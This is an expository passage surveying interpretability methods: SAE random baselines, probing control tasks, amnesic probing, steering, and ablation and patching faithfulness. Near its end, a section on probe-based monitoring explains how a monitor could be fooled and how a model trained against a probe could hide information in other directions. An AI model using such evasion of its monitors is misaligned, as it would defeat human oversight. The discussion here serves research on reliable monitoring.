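Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three random versions of each model. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was similar but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every embedding, so a word's input was different each time it appeared.

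They measured interpretability on 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The random versions' explained variance was also closer to the trained model's than the control's was. In the smallest model, the random versions had relatively low interpretability scores. This fits with Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Random networks therefore match trained ones in some settings but not all.

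One of the random latents shows how an untrained model can get a good score. It was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The automatic description, nouns for people or entities with authority over something, was wrong. But a latent that responds to one token is usually easy to describe, and a random network can have such latents because it still transforms each token consistently.

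Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why this structure might survive. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z is sparse and the columns of D are feature directions. A random layer W turns it into

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

Multiplying an input Dz by a random weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which keeps the same sparse z but has new directions WD. This argument covers only the linear part of a network. In toy experiments with ReLU networks, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their results are explained by sparsity already in the input or by sparsity the random layers add.

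One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t, counted over the texts that activate it most. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things, and was usually lower in the random ones. It was also high in the noise control, whose latents followed no consistent pattern, so high entropy is weak evidence of abstraction unless the latent is also easy to describe. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, latents that had high entropy and were easy to describe appeared only in the trained version. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and entropy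 is only a proxy for abstraction because it measures how widely a latent's responses are spread across tokens.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. One of the designs, Matryoshka, arranges its latents in a hierarchy.

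When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka had an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent (1 means the same direction). TopK found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

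In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. Explained variance was about 71% for all four SAE designs. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them common. With the frequencies drawn this way, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, which helps explain the gap between explained variance and recovery. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

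Explained variance may still be useful for ranking designs. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. With k set to 20, TopK had the highest explained variance (0.897), followed by JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and the designs ranked in the same order by how closely their latents matched the true features. But JumpReLU had an average best match of only 0.441 despite an explained variance of 0.844, so a high explained variance did not mean that the design had found the features.

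### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with three partly random versions. The frozen-decoder version has fixed random decoder directions, but its encoder is trained. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The frozen-encoder version has fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, and only its thresholds and decoder are trained.

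The baselines were trained on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. In the headline comparison, they scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The sparse probing and causal editing scores come from the fuller results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three runs.

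| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The headline result uses the best baseline for each score, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all of them. The frozen decoder came close on sparse probing but did much worse on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across all the models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Training does improve the scores, but by small margins on the tasks researchers use to argue that an SAE has found real features.

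The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still gain a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature. These latents can therefore partly line up with an arbitrary feature, and the encoder is free to learn, though Korznikov and colleagues are right that the latents have practically no chance of lining up with it closely.

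Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 reduces this problem, because a latent can then gain a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature. At that limit, the scores were 0.637 for sparse probing and 0.681 for causal editing, so most of the performance remained.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because it fails to change the target fact but leaves every other fact alone. One frozen decoder on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, barely above an edit that does nothing, so the frozen decoders' similar scores there show little about random directions. Layer 12 is a better test because the trained SAE scored 0.72 there.

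Sparse probing has a multiple-comparisons problem, more like that of the dead salmon study. Gemma's SAEs have 73,728 latents, and the researcher picks the one that best separates positive from negative examples. Korznikov and colleagues argue that with so many candidates, some will match a concept by chance. Gemma's training could also raise the score, because a random direction through its activations may pick up sentiment that is already readable there.

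### Random model or random tool

The meaning of a high score depends on which part of the experiment was random. Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the SAE in full. When the score stayed high, it could not be evidence that the language model had learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model's trained weights and randomised part of the SAE. A high score in their experiment may still depend on what Gemma or Llama learned, but it is poor evidence that training the SAE found the right features.

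A metric can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Token entropy separated trained from random Pythia models, but neither paper tested whether it separates trained SAEs from partly random ones. Claiming that an SAE found features the model learned requires both baselines. Control tasks also test the tool without changing the model, by training a probe on arbitrary labels.

### Failing and passing

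Neither experiment shows that SAE features are false. In the odds formula, a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A trained model's latents could track abstract ideas while a random model's track single words, and the two models could still get the same interpretability score. Heap and colleagues' entropy results suggest that this happens to some extent. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs capture nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

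Testing one latent at a time could also be unfair, because SAEs may represent concepts with groups of latents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by letting the probe use five latents, and concluded that trained SAEs still had no substantial advantage. Their data give the objection slightly more support than that conclusion suggests. In five of the six pairings of SAE design and model layer, the relative gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline was wider with five latents than with one. For BatchTopK at layer 12, accuracy was 84.9% for the trained SAE and 79.7% for the best baseline, so the baseline made about a third more errors. The objection is weaker for work that labels or edits single latents, because that work assumes each one means something by itself.

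The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence against particular SAEs because the true features were known and most designs missed them. It is less clear how far this result applies to language models. TopK did much better than the other designs on the synthetic data, but on Gemma its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one.

Beating a random baseline shows that a metric's score depends on training. Méloux and colleagues call correcting dead-salmon errors "a very low bar". The weight metric α roughly meets that bar, yet it was a poor indicator of how much a network relied on a layer. The same problem arises in the three-unit network. If x can't be read from random units, unit c will easily beat the random baseline, even though the network never uses it.

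## Does information that can be read from activations affect the output?

Information can be readable without affecting the output, as unit c in the three-unit network shows. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses probing as a method, compares probes to tests of whether a drug binds to a receptor. Such tests don't show whether the drug helps the patient.

### What probe accuracy mixes together

A linear probe takes the activations h at one layer and gives each possible label a probability:

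p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per label, b holds one constant per label, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two labels, this reduces to p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The vector w is the probe's direction in activation space. Training the probe adjusts these weights and constants while the network stays frozen.

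A probe's accuracy depends on the information in the activations, the probe's capacity and regularities in the data. For example, when a probe is trained to name each word's part of speech, the activations may contain the grammatical category, but they also contain the word's identity, so a flexible probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun. This works well because many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve everything in the input.

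### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang use a control task to measure how much a probe memorises. They give every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

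For example, suppose 90 of 100 test words appeared in the probe's training data, and there are 45 equally common tags. A probe that memorises perfectly gets those 90 right and guesses the other 10, so it scores about 90.2% on the control task. If it scores 97% on the real tags, its selectivity is 6.8 points. A second probe that also scores 97% on the real tags but only 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 37 points. The second probe's accuracy is better evidence that grammatical category is easy to read from the activations.

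On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's word embeddings, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer added almost nothing.

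Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that accuracy on control tasks depends partly on the activations, although their paper describes these tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. The same linear probe scored 75.7% on the control task with the untrained network's activations, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. Only the activations changed, so control accuracy must partly measure how easily a probe can read a word's identity from them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether only the probe can learn control tasks. Its method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would suggest that the method is unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

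A control task also has to offer the probe the same shortcut as the real task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random successful patch above a random failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

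*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs more complexity or more data to reach the same accuracy gets a worse score. Both approaches give more reliable evidence about what can be read from activations, but neither tests whether the model uses that information.

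### Training networks that cannot benefit from a property

If probe accuracy reflected what a network needs for its task, accuracy for a property should fall when that property cannot help with the task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training new networks on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help separate the three answers. They trained others of the same kinds on an equally large sample of the full dataset. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses. They did the same for whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

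These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Trained on varied sentences | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% |

In 12 comparisons across four network designs and three properties, holding the property constant never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Accuracy rose slightly in two of them.

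Much of the information came from the word embeddings. Ravichander and colleagues had started the networks with embeddings pretrained on large amounts of text. With random starting embeddings, the averaging network's probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above guessing. Networks trained from scratch also encoded properties that their task did not require. In artificial tasks, networks even encoded a property that was random noise.

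Ravichander and colleagues selected sentences by labelling tense automatically. Their method agreed with the benchmark's labels 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses probably remained. Keeping tense constant also does not train a network to erase tense information it already has. The results show that probe accuracy could not distinguish a network that might have benefited from tense from one that had almost no opportunity to, but they don't show that the comparison networks ignored tense.

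### Removing a property from a trained network

Amnesic probing tests use without training a new network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and remove the direction it relies on. For a single direction ŵ of length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

They then train another probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If the network still performs as well with the edited activations, they conclude that it did not rely on the property at that point.

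Elazar and colleagues applied this to the final layer of BERT, which has 768 units, and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
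| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe detected the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59% from always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not make the model's output worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few for a precise estimate, but the phrase results alone show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee an effect on the output.

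These results apply only to BERT's final layer, since an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. They also depend on whether BERT can see the words. The table covers visible words, but BERT was trained to fill in hidden ones. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4.

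Removing this many directions can also destroy unrelated information. Removing 738 random directions cut BERT's accuracy from 94% to 12%. For hidden words, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.67%, so that comparison provides no evidence that BERT used the relations. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored accuracy fully for broad part of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations.

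Removing too little information is equally misleading. Many researchers delete a single probe direction and treat a small effect as evidence that the model does not need the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) gives the example of activations h = (y, y), which hold the same value twice. If a probe uses only the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover y perfectly. The model then fails if the next layer uses the first copy, even though y is still present, but is unaffected if that layer uses the second.

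Jiang found that small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones, encoded the same information in more than one direction. After he deleted the direction the original probe used, newly trained probes regained the original accuracy in every case he checked. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until probes failed or he had removed 100 lowered the models' above-chance accuracy by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing as many random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%.

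The tenth combination was Mamba, a type of recurrent model, tracking whether a count was odd or even. In one of its four training runs, a linear probe could no longer read the answer after Jiang removed 23 directions, but the model still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear form of the information, which this method does not remove. Most of the larger pretrained models still had readable information when Jiang reached his limit on removed directions, so their losses underestimate the effect of complete removal.

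*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes a property's value instead of removing it. This can test whether the output changes in the direction expected from the new value, which a general loss of accuracy does not show.

### Strong and weak representations

Some metrics measure how much of the activation a feature takes up. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether this reflects the feature's importance. They trained networks to compute several features of the same input, and gave the features equivalent roles in the task. Some were easy, such as a linear function of the input, and others required more complicated nonlinear calculations. The networks learned to compute both kinds equally well, but their activations represented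 the easy ones far more strongly. Features that a network learned earlier also tended to have stronger representations.

An example shows how this affects metrics based on variance. Let e be an easy feature and d a hard one, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activations be (3e, d). The easy feature accounts for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance, but the next layer can still recover both features perfectly by dividing the first number by 3. A researcher who summarised these activations by their main direction of variation would keep e and lose d, even though the network needs both.

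Similarity metrics have the same bias. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations, X and Y, on the same inputs:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each column of X and Y has an average of zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 0 if the activations have no linear relationship and 1 if they are identical up to rotation and overall scale. The network with activations (3e, d) scores 0.99 against one that represents only e, even though that network does only half of the task, and 0.11 against one that represents only d.

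In a follow-up, *Representation Biases* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues show that this bias can distort principal component analysis, regression and representational similarity analysis. They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the pattern of activity would reveal very little about the calculation. These cases are artificial, and the size of the bias in large language models is uncertain. But they show that variance and overall similarity cannot serve as general measures of how much a feature contributes to the output.

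### Steering along a probe's direction

Another way to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads is to push activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes to match. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) did this for six Pythia language models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Xun used four families of tasks. One contrasted answer formats, one added distracting cues, one set the right answer against the model's prior expectation, and one added interference from a related but wrong pattern. This gave 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family.

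For each combination, Xun first measured how well a probe could read the target variable. The second measurement was how well the model's own output separated the possible answers, using the score

s(x) = (score of the correct token) − (highest score of any other token).

The third was the average change in s after adding λŵ to the activations, where ŵ is the probe's direction with length 1. Xun compared this effect, e, with the effects of equally large edits in random directions:

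z = (e − average random effect) / (standard deviation of random effects)

The probe's AUROC was at least 0.990 on development data at every model size from step 1,000 on. The models' own outputs took much longer to separate the answers. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the final checkpoint. Steering had little effect throughout. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, so Xun could not distinguish the probe's direction from random ones.

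Four of the other five results were negative, meaning that steering towards the right answer made the model less likely to give it. The only positive one, 2.49 for the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by the next checkpoint. If the 48 results were independent and steering had no special effect, about two would fall outside the range by chance, and five or more would do so in about one in 15 such experiments. The negative results are harder to attribute to chance because all four came from the 12 combinations at steps 1,000 and 2,000, where chance would produce about 0.3 negative results outside the range.

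A null result also depends on the precision of the test. The largest effect of a length-1 edit anywhere in Xun's study was 0.016. Random edits typically changed the score by 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion-parameter one, so an effect of 0.016 would have been hard to distinguish from noise in either model. Xun reports that stronger edits did not help, but does not list the strengths tested.

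The probe scores also need an untrained model as a baseline, but the study has none because Xun's earliest checkpoint is step 1,000. The tasks are controlled contrasts between prompts, and some of those contrasts might also be readable from a random network's activations.

Xun explains the weak steering by comparing it with C, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction. C grew up to 57-fold during training, and by the end, the effect of a length-1 edit divided by C was only about 0.1% in the three largest models. Xun concludes that the later layers rely less and less on this component, but the ratio can't support that conclusion. If the answer score changes by g per unit along the direction, the component contributes about gC to the score, while Xun's ratio is g/C. For a given g, a larger C would raise the contribution but lower the ratio. Xun may still be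 right that this direction matters little, because the implied contribution in the largest model is only about 0.005.

A probe may also use a different direction from the one the model uses. Suppose a layer has activations h₁ = y + n and h₂ = n, where y is +1 or −1 and n is noise between −0.4 and 0.4. A probe can read y exactly from h₁ − h₂, while the model answers with the sign of h₁ + h₂ = y + 2n, which always equals y. Steering along the probe's direction raises h₁ and lowers h₂ by the same amount, so the model's answer doesn't change even though it depends on information about y.

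Jiang found a similar contrast in a trained network. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model tracking odd and even counts, deleting one probe direction had almost no effect, but patching the full activation at one position restored 97.5% of the difference in output between the original and altered inputs.

Xun fixed the main hypotheses and decision rules in advance and reported all 48 steering results, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. The results did not clearly settle either of the two main hypotheses. The first was about whether the start of controllability shifts with model size, and the estimated slope was 0.24 (95% interval −0.60 to 0.87). The second was about progress over training, and the results agreed for three model sizes but were inconclusive for the other three. About 35% of the combinations moved backwards on Xun's measure of development. A replication on two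 sizes of another model, OLMo-2, found weaker results in the same direction, and the preregistered rules limited its rating to "weak". The study is a single-author preprint. It shows that a variable can be easy to read while small edits along the probe's direction do little, but it does not establish that Pythia makes no use of the variable.

### Steering with larger edits

In another experiment on Pythia, steering along directions from a probe had large effects. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models prompts that paired several entities with tasks, followed by distracting words and a question about one entity's task. When the model answered incorrectly, they added a vector pointing from the model's answer towards another answer. The vector was half as long as the activation. They tried both the correct answer and the answer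 read by the probe as targets, and they also tried a random direction.

| Model and training step | Wrong answers | Repaired with correct target | Repaired with probe's target | Repaired with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 221 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
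| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

At step 8,000, edits towards the correct answer succeeded 80% of the time in the smaller model, while edits towards the probe's answer succeeded 19% of the time. The two edits differed only when the probe's answer was wrong, so the probe's errors account for the whole gap. Better targets probably explain much of the later improvement at this size, although the published totals are not enough to prove this. In the larger model, both success rates rose substantially.

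Steering towards the probe's target can fix wrong answers, but it can also spoil correct ones. Across all trials at step 8,000, it slightly lowered the smaller model's accuracy, from 25.5% to 23.8%. At the final checkpoint, it raised the same model's accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

These results do not directly contradict Xun's, because the tasks, outcome measures and edits differed. The size of the edit may be especially important. Xun's main measurement used an edit of length 1, while the typical component along the probe's direction was 2.16 in the largest model at the end of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha changed the activation by half its total length. They also point out that successful steering does not show that the unedited model uses the same direction.

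They also show that a model can answer incorrectly without losing the right answer on the way to the output, although people often infer such a loss when a probe finds the right answer in the model's activations. For example, suppose the correct class Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of Z − 2. Class 1 then scores −2 or −1, so the model always chooses class 0. If the two classes are equally common, this choice is wrong half the time, but Z can still be recovered exactly from the score for class 1.

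Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the final step of a late Pythia-1.4B checkpoint discards the answer. They trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores for the possible answers. On the model's errors, neither decoder detectably outperformed the other. This result does not support the idea that the final step discarded the answer, although the comparison could have missed a difference because it used only 20 training examples per answer.

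### When correlation is enough

A probe used only as a monitor does not have to explain how the model works. An operator who wants to know whether a model is processing a certain kind of request needs P(property | probe score). A claim that the model uses the information is instead about P(output | do(h := h′)), the effect of changing the activations. In the three-unit network, unit c works as well as a or b for monitoring x, as long as c continues to match x on the inputs the operator cares about.

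Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms when the property it detects is rare. Suppose a probe detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, the probe correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common the property is.

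A monitor can also fail when the correlation it relies on changes. For example, a probe trained on data with only male doctors may miss female ones. Updating the model can make a probe less accurate too. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through further training on coding tasks and found that the accuracy of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while probes refitted at each stage fell only to 79.2%. In Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with an added constant, fitted to activations from before and after the training, restored their performance in all nine cases, so the activations still contained the information in a changed form.

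A monitor is less reliable if someone has a reason to defeat it. In the three-unit network, an attacker who could reverse c alone would fool a probe on that unit without changing the output. Reversing a would fool a probe on a, but it would also reduce the sum to zero and so affect the model's answer. Knowing which information a model uses can therefore help decide where to monitor it. Training a model to lower a probe's score carries a similar risk. Jiang found the same information in many directions, so a model could stop representing it along the monitored direction and keep it in others.

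Dingeto's proposed solution is to change the model itself by adding a term to the training objective that rewards keeping chosen content readable by a linear classifier. In Pythia-160M, newly fitted probes for that content reached an AUROC of 0.95–1.00, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the extra term. In one version with 64 target words, the term increased prediction loss by an average of 0.010 nats.

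He also tested the probes against an adversary that edited written explanations of the activations to make them false while keeping their scores high on an automatic test. The probes detected the false explanations with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 for the model without the extra training. The adversary could change only the text, so the experiment did not test a model that learns to hide information from its monitor.

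## What does changing activations in a trained model prove?

Ablation and activation patching can test whether a trained model uses the information a probe detects. Both give direct evidence about the model, but the size of the effect depends on the experimental setup, and one result can fit several explanations.

Most of the experiments below use transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model converts the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

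### Ablation

To ablate an attention head, a researcher first runs the model on a set of prompts and records its performance. The researcher then runs the same prompts again, overwrites the head's output each time, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The change in performance is the effect of the ablation. There are three common replacement values:

- **Zero ablation** sets the head's output to zero.
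- **Mean ablation** uses the head's average output over some set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation** uses the head's output on a different prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that replacing an activation with its mean or a resampled value removes only information that varies across the prompts. Replacing it with zero also removes information that stays constant, such as a signal that the next word should be a name.

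Zero can also be a more extreme value than it looks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three replacements on one scale by pairing each prompt with a counterpart that has the opposite answer:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the activations on the two prompts, and Δ is the counterpart's activation minus the original one. λ is always +1 at the original activation and −1 at the counterpart's. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the false version. Then m is 4, Δ is −2 and λ is v − 4. Replacing the activation with m gives λ = 0, but replacing it with zero gives λ = −4. If later layers treat low values as evidence of falsehood, zero ablation makes that evidence four times as strong as it is for the false version, instead of removing it.

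### Activation patching

Patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. A standard test is the indirect object task, with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", and performance is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The corrupted prompt has the same form but three unrelated names, so it gives no reason to prefer either answer.

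The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and inserts one stored activation. The normalised effect is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted prompt and 3 after the patch, the effect is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75, which means the patch has restored three quarters of the difference.

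This doesn't mean that the patched part does three quarters of the work. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run and measuring how much of the difference disappears. Consider a model whose logit difference depends on two parts, a and b, which are both 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Logit difference | Share restored by a alone | Share lost by corrupting a alone |
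|---|---|---|
| The larger of a and b | 1 | 0 |
| The average of a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The smaller of a and b | 0 | 1 |

The model uses a in all three cases, but each experiment alone would fail to show this in one case. In the first case, a and b each restore the full difference, so their effects add up to 2.

If changing the activations of one part of a model raises or lowers its performance, that is evidence that the model uses the part on the tested prompts. If removing the part greatly lowers performance, that is evidence that the part is necessary at test time, given the value that replaced its activations. Finding no effect is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the part, because another part may substitute for it. None of these results shows whether the part was necessary for learning.

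### Testing a circuit

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that is thought to perform a task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the full model's performance remains, which gives a faithfulness score. For the indirect object task, this score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known circuit for this task, found in GPT-2 small, and reports a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by its connections but ablated whole heads outside it, which left intact all connections between the circuit's heads, including those that weren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average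 score was close to 150%, according to an online post about the paper. Using resampled values instead of means lowered the score, and so did ablating at every position in the text.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 3. Averaging first gives 3.5/3, or 117%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 300%, which average 190%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the other order gave much higher scores, and that some single prompts scored above 10,000%. A circuit can therefore score near 100% on average while matching the model on few individual prompts.

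Another circuit, for naming the sport an athlete plays, did well when Miller and colleagues replaced the values on connections outside it with averages, but its accuracy fell to zero when they used resampled values. A resampled value carries information about a different athlete, so it pushes the model towards a particular wrong sport, which an average doesn't do. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original finding, because ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement.

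Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program for computing the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of the same length. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this model and another like it, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to find a circuit and to define the correct one.

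This explains some of the disagreement, since zero and resample ablation measure different things. The score for the indirect object circuit also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations, but that number doesn't change what the score is meant to measure. About four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%, and a mean over so few prompts is a noisy estimate.

Changing the value that replaces an activation can reverse a result. In a LessWrong post, *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, zero ablation of one head lowered a sparse autoencoder feature by 57%, while mean ablation raised it by 7%. Ablating another head lowered a different feature by about 30% with both methods, so that result is more convincing. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes using the constant that harms performance least, so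 that less of the damage comes from an arbitrary value.

### When other parts compensate

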